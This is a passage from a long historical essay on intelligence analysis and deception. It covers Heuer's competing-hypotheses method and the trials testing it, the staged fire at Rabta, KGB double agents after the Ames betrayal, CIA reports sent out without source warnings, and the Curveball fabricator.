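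Finally, an analyst can predict what should happen if the source is false, and wait to see whether it does. Golitsyn's forecast that a false defector would appear was a poor test of Nosenko, because a genuine defector would have fitted it equally well. The forecast that the newcomer would try to discredit Golitsyn was a better test, and it turned out to be wrong. Nosenko never spoke badly of Golitsyn and confirmed much of what he had said. Testing predictions can be slow, however. Later defectors did not mention any master plot, but their silence took years to become convincing, and Nosenko was imprisoned for several of those years.

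Heuer recommends using all five tests because they draw on different evidence. Nosenko's critics focused on the contradictions in his story, while his supporters focused on the value of his information, so the two sides largely ignored each other's arguments.

### Why a suspicion of deception is hard to disprove

In his 1981 article, Heuer had already used Nosenko to illustrate a general problem. He argued that once an analyst assumes deception, the idea is "almost immune to disconfirmation". A competent deceiver tries to look genuine, so evidence that a source is genuine also fits the theory that he is a good fake, and so do his mistakes, because fakes slip up. When Nosenko said in 1964 that he wanted to defect, he spoke without emotion, and one CIA officer suspected that he had rehearsed. When he later became upset under aggressive questioning, his interrogators counted that against him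 too. A genuine defector might have behaved the same way both times.

Suppose that 90 per cent of false defectors and 90 per cent of genuine ones would contradict themselves under years of hostile questioning. Then a contradiction would not change the odds that Nosenko was false, and neither would a second one of the same kind. To judge Bagley's 835 pages, a reader would have to know how many contradictions a genuine defector would have produced under the same questioning. Heuer cites research in which extra information generally made people more confident without making them more accurate.

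Evidence could still discredit the theory of a master plot, but only slowly. Each new defector who knew nothing of the plot counted against the theory, unless he was part of the plot himself. By 1987, anyone who still believed it had to suppose that the KGB everyone knew was little more than a cover organisation, and that most of its officers did not know this.

Deception also appeals to people as an explanation because it gives order to events that may have come from accidents and blunders. People also remember famous deceptions more easily than the many occasions when nobody attempted one. Intelligence officers have a further reason to favour it, since colleagues often see detecting a trick as a sign of penetrating analysis. But according to Heuer, many analysts avoid considering deception, because taking it seriously undermines whatever evidence they have.

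Telling analysts to be more alert may therefore do little good. Heuer grants that an analyst who has never considered deception may notice something new once he does. But an alert analyst also trusts every report a little less, and so relies more on what he already believed. If he looks for the planted report, he will probably pick one that contradicts his beliefs. A deceiver who is reinforcing those beliefs has planted the reports that agree with them, so the analyst discards true reports and keeps the planted ones. In June 1944, for example, the Germans suspected a trick but thought the Normandy landing was the diversion.

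### Ten captured war plans

Among the cases that Barton Whaley collected were ten in which an army's detailed plans reached the enemy before an attack. Five were fakes that the attacker had planted, and five were genuine plans that had leaked. Heuer reports what the targets made of them:

| | Target accepted the plan | Target rejected the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake plan | 5 | 0 | 5 |
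| Genuine plan | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The targets judged only one of the ten plans correctly. Five of the six plans they accepted were fake, and all four they rejected were genuine. Someone who tossed a coin for each plan would do this badly only about once in a hundred attempts.

The targets probably believed what they expected, as the Germans did about Calais. A commander who judges plans by his expectations will tend to believe fake ones, which usually match those expectations, and reject real plans for a surprise attack, which are designed to depart from them. An intelligence service can also wrongly reject a peaceful offer. In 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that the Egyptian president's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a trick.

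Ten cases are too few to establish a rate. Four rejections out of five genuine plans are consistent with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 28 to over 99 per cent. How Whaley chose his cases matters even more, because he was studying surprise and deception. If a commander captures a genuine plan, believes it and meets the attack in strength, there is no surprise, and the case probably never enters the list. Targets in general must have judged captured plans correctly more often than one time in ten. But the cases show that armies have rejected real warnings, so a service that simply rejects more reports will sometimes reject a genuine one that it needs.

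### Competing hypotheses and the fire at Rabta

Heuer drew a practical lesson from the Nosenko files. He decided that Bagley had written a prosecutor's brief and Solie a defence lawyer's, and that each had picked the evidence that suited him. He wanted a method that would make an analyst compare several explanations against the same evidence. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, he set it out in eight steps:

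1. List the possible explanations, or hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including any evidence that ought to exist but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
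5. Try to disprove each hypothesis, and prefer the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that may be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, as well as which one is likeliest.
8. Say what future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer's method had an early success with a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta. In 1990 the plant appeared to have burned, and American intelligence reported the fire as real. An analyst in the CIA's weapons office, who had recently taken a course on deception, re-examined the case using the method. As Bruce recounts, the Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke, and sent ambulances to suggest casualties. The plant was intact and still producing chemical weapons.

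The matrix below is a simplified illustration based on these details, and not the analyst's own:

| Evidence | An accident burned the plant | Saboteurs burned the plant | Libya staged the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke over the plant | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Ambulances at the scene | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Dark marks on the walls | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
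| The marks are paint | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Burned tyres at the site | Weakly inconsistent | Weakly inconsistent | Consistent |
| Production continues | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

An analyst who had thought only of an accident could have counted the smoke, the ambulances and the dark marks as three confirmations. In the matrix they fit every hypothesis, so the analyst drops them at the fourth step. The paint, the tyres and the continuing production all count against a fire that destroyed the plant. They don't distinguish accident from sabotage, so if the fire had been real, the analyst would have needed other evidence to tell which it was. At the sixth step, the analyst would ask whether the conclusion still holds if somebody has misread the paint. Continuing production would still be hard to reconcile with a burned-out plant.

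The matrix leaves out the possibility that a small fire broke out and Libya exaggerated it. This would fit the last three rows about as well as a fire staged from the start. The method cannot test an explanation that nobody has written down, and experiments suggest that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities.

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for updating a belief on new evidence, explains why the first three rows drop out, and it also measures how much the others should count:

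odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the fire was staged ÷ its probability if the fire was real)

Suppose the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 9 that Libya staged the fire, which is a 10 per cent chance. Smoke is about equally likely in a staged fire and a real one, so seeing it leaves the odds unchanged. Painted burn marks might have a probability of 0.4 in a staged fire and 0.01 in a real one, so finding them multiplies the odds by 40, to 40 to 9, or about 82 per cent. The Libyans needed analysts to treat the smoke and the ambulances as strong evidence of a real fire, although a staged fire would produce them too.

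### Trials of the method

Heuer's chapter describes the method as "a surprisingly effective, proven process", but for years hardly anyone tested it. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of analysts from the same cohort as they judged the probabilities of several hypotheses. One group had recently trained in the method and used it, while the other had no such training and worked without it. The analysts who used the method were marginally less accurate. Their probabilities were also less coherent, meaning that they more often broke rules such as the requirement that the probabilities of all the possible explanations add up to 100 per cent. When the researchers statistically adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly and then combined the analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61 per cent, a much larger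 effect than that of the method.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts trained in it did not follow all the steps. The researchers found mixed evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and some signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Whitesmith (2019) found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

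These early tests mostly used evidence that participants could treat as accurate, which intelligence analysts can rarely do. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants reports that varied in source reliability and content credibility. The method still did not make their probability judgments more coherent. In experiments published in 2024, a similar matrix did not make people more sensitive to the credibility of evidence either. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts in one of those experiments showed no confirmation bias, so the method may sometimes address a bias that the analyst does not have.

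Part of the difficulty is how the method scores hypotheses. An analyst counts the evidence against each one, gives little weight to the evidence for it, and has no place to enter how likely it was at the start. Dhami and colleagues point out that the result will therefore sometimes differ from what Bayes' theorem gives, for example when one hypothesis was much more likely than the others beforehand. This is a serious weakness in deception cases because major deceptions are rare, and an analyst needs to account for that.

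The method's defenders reply that it encourages critical thinking. Bruce, who taught the deception course with Heuer, holds that structured techniques have proved useful for adding rigour and reducing bias. Heuer also valued the written record, which lets others see what an analyst considered and how he reached his judgement. The trials do not settle all of this, because researchers usually supply the hypotheses, whereas the decisive step at Rabta was probably listing a staged fire as a possibility. But Rabta is a single success, chosen by an advocate, and nobody knows how many staged fires other analysts missed with the same method. On the present evidence, a matrix is useful for working out what to look for next, but analysts should not rely on it to calculate the answer.

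### Counter-deception units

In 1981 Heuer proposed another remedy, a staff that would argue that deception was occurring, for use on problems too large for one analyst to examine from both sides. According to Bruce, who advocates a third attempt, American agencies have twice built specialist units of this kind and let both decline.

The first attempt began under William Casey, President Reagan's CIA director. In 1982 the CIA set up the Foreign Intelligence Capabilities Group, which had fewer than ten analysts and soon took up foreign deception. An interagency committee followed in 1984, and the deception course and the first national estimate of Soviet deception in nearly 30 years followed in 1985. Many of the CIA's operations officers resisted. They were still recovering from the master plot and saw strategic deception as an imaginary threat that had already damaged their work. At a 1984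 conference of about 75 officials and experts, Bruce divided the participants into believers, non-believers and agnostics, and few changed their minds.

Casey left in January 1987, and the group did not last long after that. Managers reassigned its analysts and gave their posts to other subjects. The CIA had already started to break up this specialist unit when an ordinary weapons analyst with about a week's training exposed the Rabta fire as a deception. The case is better evidence for the training than for a separate unit. The CIA later dropped the course too, citing a lack of interest.

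James Woolsey, who became director in 1993, compared intelligence without deception training to a navy that did not teach its sailors to swim. A 1994 review found that the agencies had lost much of their ability to analyse deception, and Woolsey ordered them to rebuild it. A new committee oversaw the work, and by 1998 the agencies had produced an estimate of denial and deception by ten foreign states. A graduate programme trained more than 750 people from 2002 to 2015, but the rest of the effort was already declining by then. Bruce thinks it was close to collapse within a year or two of the 2002 intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons.

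He gives three reasons for the decline. Deception concerns collectors, analysts and counterintelligence officers alike, so the units never fitted well into any one department, and managers kept reorganising them. As the subject gained acceptance, managers could also argue that every analyst was now a deception analyst and that specialists were unnecessary, and so the agencies lost expertise and institutional memory. Finally, analysts rarely uncover a major deception, which made it hard for the units to compete for money with work on more immediate threats such as terrorism.

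Bruce's account also suggests a less respectable reason, which is that an analyst who uncovers a successful deception also shows that colleagues fell for it. The CIA's correction of its Rabta reports was controversial on those grounds, and such discoveries won the specialists few allies.

Bruce calls the argument against new units reasonable, since money is limited and major deceptions are rare. He supports creating them by citing his own study of eight major intelligence failures, in which deception contributed to six. But he studied only failures, so the figure doesn't show how often deception occurs in ordinary work, and a unit might search for years without finding a case. Heuer expected officers who watch for a particular threat to overestimate how likely it is, and a unit that studied only deception would be tempted to do the same, as Angleton's staff were.

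## Soviet double agents and the CIA's missing warnings, 1986-1994

In the second half of the 1980s, while a few CIA analysts were studying Soviet deception, the KGB was running double agents against the agency's Soviet division. Some CIA officers who knew or suspected that these agents worked for Moscow still passed the agents' reports to the Pentagon and the White House without the warning that the agency's rules required.

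A traitor had told the KGB how the CIA distinguished genuine sources from false ones, which made the KGB's double agents harder to recognise. The CIA's failure to give warnings was a separate problem, because it had already begun to doubt the sources involved.

### What Aldrich Ames gave away

In September 1983 Aldrich Ames became head of the CIA's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations. His work included reviewing whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). He could also find out about CIA operations against Soviet intelligence officers anywhere in the world. He began spying for the KGB in April 1985 and continued, later for its Russian successor, until the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

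Ames first named several agents whom the CIA already knew were dangles and was running only to learn what the KGB wanted. Alexander Orleans (2025), in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, explains that Ames considered this a moral way to make money because the agents gave the CIA only false information and the KGB would not punish its own people. But the KGB learned which of its dangles had failed. In June Ames named more than a dozen Soviet officials who really were spying for the United States. The CIA lost one agent after another during 1985 and 1986, and at least nine of those he betrayed died.

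The KGB's earlier dangles had weaknesses that the CIA could recognise. They brought little valuable true information, because no Soviet officer wanted to be responsible for releasing it. Ames said after his arrest that nobody in the Soviet military would approve giving away even a worthless document, for fear of a treason charge months later. The British had dealt with this problem in 1941 by having a committee clear what double agents could say. The KGB also avoided using its own staff officers, who knew a great deal and might defect in earnest, so its dangles tended to claim only occasional access to anything important.

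In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA case officer, reviewed sources whom James Angleton had condemned as plants and concluded that most were probably genuine. He also found that the KGB had not dangled a staff officer in any of these cases. There is no public evidence that Gerber thought the KGB would never do so, but by the mid-1980s much of the CIA's Soviet division treated that as a working rule. FBI agents had separately come to the same view. Ames had served in the division several times and later coached the KGB on its dangles. Orleans infers from Ames's career that he probably told the KGB about the rule.

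A rule of this kind loses its value when the opponent learns it. Suppose one genuine KGB volunteer in five is a staff officer, but only one dangle in a hundred is. Learning that a volunteer is a staff officer multiplies the odds that he is genuine by 20. If the KGB finds out about the rule and uses staff officers for half its dangles, the same fact multiplies the odds by 0.4, so it counts somewhat against him. The CIA officer assessing the volunteer sees the same evidence in both cases, and unless he suspects that somebody has revealed the rule to the KGB, he will keep multiplying by 20.

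### The volunteer on the night train

The KGB needed to stop the CIA from concluding that a traitor had caused its losses, so it supplied other explanations. Between March and October 1986, a CIA officer in Bonn received six letters from an anonymous "Mister X", who claimed to be a KGB officer. He said the KGB had caught one of the lost agents through a technical penetration of the CIA's Moscow station. The CIA later decided that Mister X did not exist. The KGB's other explanation was that its Second Chief Directorate, which handled counterintelligence inside the Soviet Union, had caught the agents through brilliant surveillance, helped by American carelessness.

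Aleksandr Zhomov delivered this second explanation. He was 32, had served in the KGB for ten years, and supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. In December 1986 his chief gave him a month to plan an operation. In May 1987 he approached Jack Downing, head of the CIA's Moscow station, in the last carriage of the overnight train to Leningrad and gave him papers that included recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife and a long note. In the note, Zhomov described his job accurately but withheld his name. He wrote that he was tired of the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing, and that he would spy for the CIA, hoping to leave for America. The CIA gave him the codename GTPROLOGUE.

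Zhomov was a staff officer, which by the division's rule suggested that he was genuine. His job also gave him a good reason to know what the CIA most wanted to find out. In June he provided a complete and accurate list of the agents it had lost in 1985 and 1986, with the fate of each, and only his explanation for the losses was false. The KGB gave up very little by sharing the list, since it had already caught everyone on it.

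Zhomov also warned that the KGB was about to send a series of dangles to keep the Moscow station too busy to handle real volunteers. From July onwards, men who matched his descriptions appeared. CIA officers took this as evidence of his access, but it could not show whether he was loyal. The KGB controlled both the forecast and the events, so the forecast would have come true whether he was honest or not. If the station turned the dangles away, the KGB might suspect a leak and arrest Zhomov, so the Soviet division told the station to accept them. The dangles soon took up most of the station's officers and time, although everyone involved knew that their information was unreliable.

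### How Zhomov controlled the contact

Zhomov's note set out how the two men would communicate. On Friday evenings Downing was to park outside one of several restaurants or cinemas, leave his car unlocked and go inside. Zhomov would get into the car, on the pretext of searching Downing's briefcase for diplomatic mail, and leave documents there. Downing could reply by putting a specially marked envelope in the briefcase. They could also exchange papers on the Leningrad train, which Downing took once every three months. Downing went out every Friday, but Zhomov came only about once a month, and Downing could not predict which week.

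The CIA therefore could not question Zhomov at length. A meeting with a source in Moscow could not safely last more than about seven minutes, and Zhomov could refuse even that, because the watchers worked for him and would notice his absence. Officers in his directorate also had no reason to travel abroad. Orleans lists six ways to test a source, including lie-detector tests, surveillance, and asking agents inside the opposing service about him. The KGB could obstruct all six in Moscow. Ames had also betrayed the CIA's agents inside Soviet intelligence, some of whom might have been able to expose Zhomov.

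The same arrangements made it safer for the KGB to use a staff officer. It had avoided doing so because a staff officer might really defect, but Zhomov could not easily defect if he stayed in Moscow and met Americans only long enough to hand over an envelope. CIA officers who considered the KGB's reason for avoiding staff officers, and not just its past practice, might have noticed that the reason barely applied to him.

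### The signs that he was false

Gerber, by then chief of the Soviet division, and his deputy, Paul Redmond, suspected Zhomov from the start but decided to run him anyway. If he was genuine, he would be extremely valuable, and if he was a dangle, his reports would show what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe. The plan was reasonable, but it only worked if the CIA could eventually tell which he was.

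After the first few months, Zhomov provided nothing that was certain to hurt the KGB. Much as earlier dangles had, he claimed limited access to information that a man in his position should have seen routinely. When counterintelligence officers drafted questions to test him, some of the division's leaders resisted sending them because they feared sharp questioning would "make him mad". His answers to the questions they did send were vague or implausible. He sometimes said he was saving his best information until the CIA got him out of the country, but he never asked when that would happen.

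The KGB also made a mistake that plainly exposed two of the promised dangles as its own. Officers at the Moscow station seem to have blamed the Second Chief Directorate's usual clumsiness. But Zhomov had said the CIA lost its agents because this same directorate was so skilful, so the station could have used the mistake to question his story.

In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the directorate, defected in New Jersey and recognised Zhomov from a photograph. Papushin, who did not know that Zhomov was in contact with the CIA, remembered him as a happily married man who doted on his daughter, but Zhomov had given his failing marriage as a reason for spying. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew of the case were voting informally after each exchange on whether Zhomov was genuine, and a majority voted that he was only about half the time.

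That month the CIA decided to test Zhomov by offering him an escape. It prepared an American passport for him and told him to travel through Estonia to Helsinki in July. This was a much harder test than any question, because he could pass only if the KGB let him leave. He never arrived in Helsinki. A man on the Leningrad train, possibly Zhomov himself, slipped an angry note to the wife of Downing's successor, complaining that the identity in the passport was too dangerous to use. In Leningrad the couple saw Zhomov working openly with the team following them. The test had worked, but it came three years after the first contact and showed the KGB one of the CIA's escape routes.

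Ames did not know about the deception. In 1990 he warned the KGB that a man codenamed GTPROLOGUE was spying for the Americans, and his handler assured him there was no danger. The KGB could also use his warnings to check his honesty, since it already knew the facts of the case.

### How far the CIA was deceived

Orleans finds no evidence that Zhomov persuaded the CIA that surveillance was a likelier explanation than a traitor. He suggests that the KGB may only have wanted to gain time. CIA investigators did not begin to look at Ames until November 1989 and did not concentrate on him until the spring of 1991. But other things also slowed the search, and nobody can say how much of the delay was due to Zhomov. Much of the public account comes from memoirs by CIA officers who worked on the case, including Milton Bearden, Gerber's successor as head of the division. These officers had some reason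 to remember themselves as sceptical.

The operation did harm in other ways. It kept the Moscow station busy, and the CIA paid Zhomov, although the amount is uncertain. In 1989 some of his information on dangles apparently led the CIA to disregard Sergey Fedorenko, a former Soviet academic who was offering genuine information. The CIA had made the same mistake when it let Golitsyn's claims count against Nosenko. Ames was one of the few who argued for Fedorenko.

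Redmond later blamed the reaction against Angleton. After years in which the CIA had suspected nearly every Soviet source, some officers refused to believe that their own agents could be false, "particularly when promotions were involved". The Abwehr's case officers had faced similar incentives. Orleans also mentions the case officer's "hunger" for a spectacular success, which tempted officers to keep doubtful sources who might turn out to be great ones.

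Ames's treason cannot account for the whole problem. East German and Cuban intelligence also ran double agents against the CIA in the 1980s, and Orleans lists both services with the Soviets among those that damaged the agency most. Ames worked on Soviet cases, so his treason does not readily explain the failure in Cuba. In the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, calls the agency's repeated acceptance of double agents "a massive but largely ignored intelligence failure". Fischer served in the agency's Soviet division and later sued the CIA, so he is not neutral, but his argument does not depend on Ames.

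### How reports lost their warnings

A controlled source may pass on much that is true, so the CIA allowed its officers to distribute information from double agents if the report clearly stated that the source was questionable or under enemy control (Risen, *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, December 1995).

Reports officers in the Soviet division wrote the source descriptions, so they were responsible for adding this warning. The division's chief approved each report. In one case that members of Congress later criticised, doubtful sources supplied documents about a new capability of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Such material could go from the analysts to the Pentagon's weapons buyers, or to the president in a document with a blue-striped border. If the reports officer left out the warning, later readers had almost no way to learn that the source was suspect.

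The team that assessed the damage from Ames's spying identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 for review. It found 95 that the CIA had sent out without an adequate warning. In 35 of these, the CIA believed that the KGB or its successor controlled the source, and in the other 60 it suspected so. The figures do not show how many reports were false, since some of the information was probably true and passed on to make the sources credible. The count of 95 may be too low, because the team did not examine every report from a suspect source.

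Officials gave different figures for how many of the 95 reached presidents. In November 1995 Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, said that 11 had, and that Bill Clinton had received at least one before he took office. In December John Deutch, the CIA's director, said that at least three had, including one from a source the CIA believed Moscow controlled. The two men may have been counting different things. Even by Deutch's count, the CIA had misinformed a president about the origin of a secret report.

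According to Time's *The CIA*, published in November 1995, Moscow had at least half a dozen double agents supplying information to the agency. If three of them described the same new fighter aircraft, an analyst who had seen no warning about the sources could have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Why officers left them out

The officers responsible thought they could separate the truth from the lies. Time magazine described one who sent senior officials 16 reports without mentioning that the sources were double agents. He defended himself by saying that the information was still valuable and accurate. Some of his colleagues also feared that a warning would distract readers from important material or lead them to ignore it. Armies had dismissed genuine war plans before, which suggests that this worry had some basis.

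But even a careful officer could let some errors through. If each of his 16 reports had a 95 per cent chance of being accurate, the chance that all 16 were accurate would be only about 44 per cent. He could also check a report best when the CIA already had other evidence on the subject and so needed the report least. A skilled deceiver would put the false items in reports for which the double agent was the only source, because those reports were more valuable and the officer had little to compare them with.

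Whoever removed the warning also decided for every later reader how far to trust the report. An analyst with satellite photographs might have checked a labelled report against them, trusting one part and discounting the rest, but he had no particular reason to do so when the label was missing.

There were less creditable motives too. The Pentagon's weapons offices wanted raw Soviet military intelligence quickly, and after the losses of 1985 the Soviet division had few other sources to offer them. In *The CIA*, a newspaper article from November 1995, Powers suggested that the agency was also hiding the loss. If the reports had suddenly stopped, the president would have asked why, and the CIA would have had to admit that its best agents had disappeared and it did not know why. Powers thought the agency's directors had gone along with this, but he conceded that there was no proof that would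 stand up in court.

Robert Gates, director from 1991 to 1993, denied knowing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Says Aides Failed to Tell Him About Ames*, he said that those responsible worked four to six levels below him and that the clandestine service habitually kept bad news from its superiors. He recalled leaving a meeting in which William Casey had given a division chief an assignment, and asking the chief whether he would tell his own boss. The chief replied, "He doesn't need to know." Gates was defending himself against Frederick Hitz, the CIA's inspector general, who wanted to hold him and two other former directors accountable. Still, most of the people the assessment named were middle-ranking reports officers and managers. Concealment by middle managers would fit Powers's explanation almost as well, since they also had reason to avoid questions about the missing agents.

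The directors had some opportunity to find out. In March 1991 Hitz reported on weaknesses in the Soviet division's counterintelligence, and a copy reached the office of William Webster, then the director. The former directors said they had never seen this report and that it did not draw attention to the problem of tainted intelligence. After the division replaced its head of reports, his successors also left out the warnings, so the practice was not the work of one person. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) concluded that the clandestine service "either failed to inform or misinformed" its readers, rejecting the claim of some CIA officials that the agency had identified the doubtful sources properly.

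A warning could also disappear after a report left the CIA. In 1993 the Pentagon received a CIA report on Russian anti-aircraft defences that stated the agency's doubts about its source. Pentagon officials told Time that the Air Force thought the report would help justify the F-22, a $73 billion stealth fighter programme. Air Force officials cut the warning from the summary they sent to John Deutch, then an under secretary of defence. Deutch became director of the CIA two years later and had to investigate the missing warnings. Unlike the Air Force officials, who cut a warning they had been given, the CIA's reports officers had at least believed that they were passing on accurate information.

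### What the reports changed

Specter said the double agents had given Americans an exaggerated picture of Soviet military strength, and the Pentagon might have wasted billions of dollars on weapons as a result. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon solely on the word of a Russian spy. Larry Combest, who chaired the House intelligence committee, pointed out that nobody had yet proved anything.

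Later reviews did not support the larger claim. A Pentagon panel found no policy or weapons purchase that the tainted reports alone had shaped. Preliminary studies by the State and Defense Departments concluded that the reports had played no significant part in any decision on policy, military doctrine or budgets. Deutch told Congress that the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin". The damage assessment did find that the reports had influenced some analysis, including studies of American conventional forces and plans for supplies and bases, and may have inflated estimates of Soviet research on cruise missiles and fighters. Specter later quoted a defence official who put the cost of speeding up some purchases at about $200 million.

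These reviews set the reports an easy standard, because a large weapons programme depends on many kinds of evidence and a reviewer could probably remove any single report without changing the decision. Removing all the tainted reports might still have made a difference, particularly if they exaggerated in the same direction. The Pentagon was also judging its own purchases. According to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), Deutch told Congress that the tainted reporting "had a substantial role in shaping the debate". His statements are compatible, because reports can influence how officials argue about a threat without determining what they buy. On the available evidence, the double agents probably made Soviet forces look somewhat stronger than they were and cost the United States some money, but nobody has shown that they changed a major decision.

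It is also unclear what Moscow gained. Deutch thought the Soviets wanted to look like a superpower with strong military research. Powers objected that frightening the Americans would have hurt the Soviet Union, which was already struggling to pay for the arms race. He speculated, without offering direct evidence, that the KGB was trying to undermine Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who wanted to slow the race.

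Losing the agents Ames betrayed may have done more harm than the false reports that followed. Risen reported that, according to Deutch, the United States had more difficulty seeing how far Russian military technology had declined and what was happening between Gorbachev and the communist hardliners. The KGB had cut off true information on these subjects by arresting the CIA's real agents. This left fewer true reports to contradict those of the KGB's double agents, although the United States still had satellites and wiretaps that the double agents could not corrupt.

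### The reforms of 1995

Deutch (1995), in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, called restoring the trust of the CIA's readers his most urgent task. He announced a Customer Review Process for sensitive reports from human sources, meant to tell readers more about the sources without intruding too far into operations. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for all the American agencies, would manage the process independently of the clandestine service.

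Deutch also changed how the CIA tested its sources. The agency had begun designing a formal Agent Validation System in 1987, after earlier problems with double agents, and introduced it in 1991. Under his reforms, analysts and counterintelligence officers would help validate each agent from the start of a case. An analyst might notice that a supposed missile engineer was wrong about fuel, or that he never revealed anything his government would want to protect. The drawback was that more people would know about each source, and an officer whose job was to review the CIA's best agents had just betrayed them.

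Deutch also said that the CIA would reward officers for the quality of the agents they recruited rather than the number. Rewarding numbers had been one reason case officers defended doubtful sources. Hitz had named 12 officers as responsible for the missing warnings, but 11 of them had already retired. Deutch reprimanded the one still at the agency and reprimanded or warned four of the retirees. He barred two other retirees from future employment with the agency, saying he would have dismissed them if they had not retired, and took no action against the remaining five.

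Better validation would not have been enough without the customer review. The new validation system was already in place in 1991, when, according to Time, CIA officials discovered that they had been receiving reports from double agents, yet they kept sending out such reports without warnings. Customer review made it harder for a reports officer to keep such doubts to himself, but a department could still cut the warning from its own summary, as the Air Force had done. The reforms also left most analysts without clear information about the sources they relied on. In February 2004, more than eight years after Deutch's statement, the CIA was again promising to tell them more.

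## Curveball: one fabricator at the end of a long chain

Curveball was the American name for an Iraqi engineer who told German intelligence officers that Saddam Hussein's government was producing biological weapons in factories mounted on trucks and railway wagons. The factories did not exist, but American officials used his account in their case for invading Iraq in March 2003. In February 2004, while the CIA was promising its analysts more information about sources, its director heard that Curveball, one of the most important sources on Iraq, had probably made up his story.

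Curveball was a liar acting for himself and, on the evidence, not a double agent. The CIA hypothesised that he lied to gain permanent asylum. Some people suspected that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown, had coached him. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a commission President Bush appointed, says the CIA found no sign that this group or any other organisation had directed him. So nobody was shaping his reports to fit a plan or watching how the Americans reacted, as the British had done with Garbo's reports to the Germans. But the officials who passed the reports along could not know this, and they skipped checks they would also have needed against a hostile service.

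### From a German refugee centre to the Pentagon

*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) dates the man's arrival in Munich to November 1999. CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him and shared the results with the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that collects information from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 of his reports. In them he described seven mobile factories, one of which had supposedly started production in 1997. He also claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

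The BND would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he would refuse to talk to them. He spoke to his German debriefers in English and Arabic, they translated his words into German, and Defense HUMINT translated the German into English. A CIA analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that this led to some misunderstandings (*Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, 2004).

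Defense HUMINT could still have asked the Germans about Curveball's career, motives and access to secret work, but it did not try. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that the service was only a "conduit", and that analysts validate a source by deciding whether they believe his information. The commission disagreed, because collectors also have to check who a source is and whether an opponent controls him. The CIA routinely tries to do this even with sources it cannot meet.

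The officer who handled the reports at Defense HUMINT does not seem to have known them well. In December 2003 he told the Senate committee that Curveball had never claimed to work on a project that produced biological agents. A month later the service corrected this, and the officer said he had misread some of the reports.

Only one American intelligence official met Curveball before the war. In May 2000 a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA examined him for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. Either might have supported his story about the accident, but the result was inconclusive. Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. The specialist told CIA colleagues that Curveball might be an alcoholic. He also thought the German case officer had "fallen in love with his asset",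 much as the Abwehr's officers had with theirs.

### What the CIA's analysts checked

The reports went to analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, who tried to check them. The analysts found the descriptions detailed and technically accurate, and American contractors confirmed that the design would work. United Nations inspectors had earlier found Iraqi notes about mobile fermentation equipment. Satellite photographs showed buildings where Curveball had said they would be.

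These checks ruled out a crude lie, but most of the results would have been about as likely if the factories had never existed. A trained engineer can describe a workable plant that nobody has built, and anyone who has visited a site can describe its buildings. The notes showed only that somebody in Iraq had considered the idea. An analyst using Heuer's matrix would have set aside most of this evidence, like the smoke at Rabta. The photographs showed no mobile factories at any of the seven sites.

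In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that a wall, visible in a photograph of one site, stood across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly took in and out. WINPAC's analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. When photographs did not show the mobile units that another source had reported near Baghdad, the analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding them. Their fear of deception helped them keep a false source, because they attributed the deception to Iraq and not to their informant. The same fear had earlier led CIA officers to reject Nosenko, who was a genuine source.

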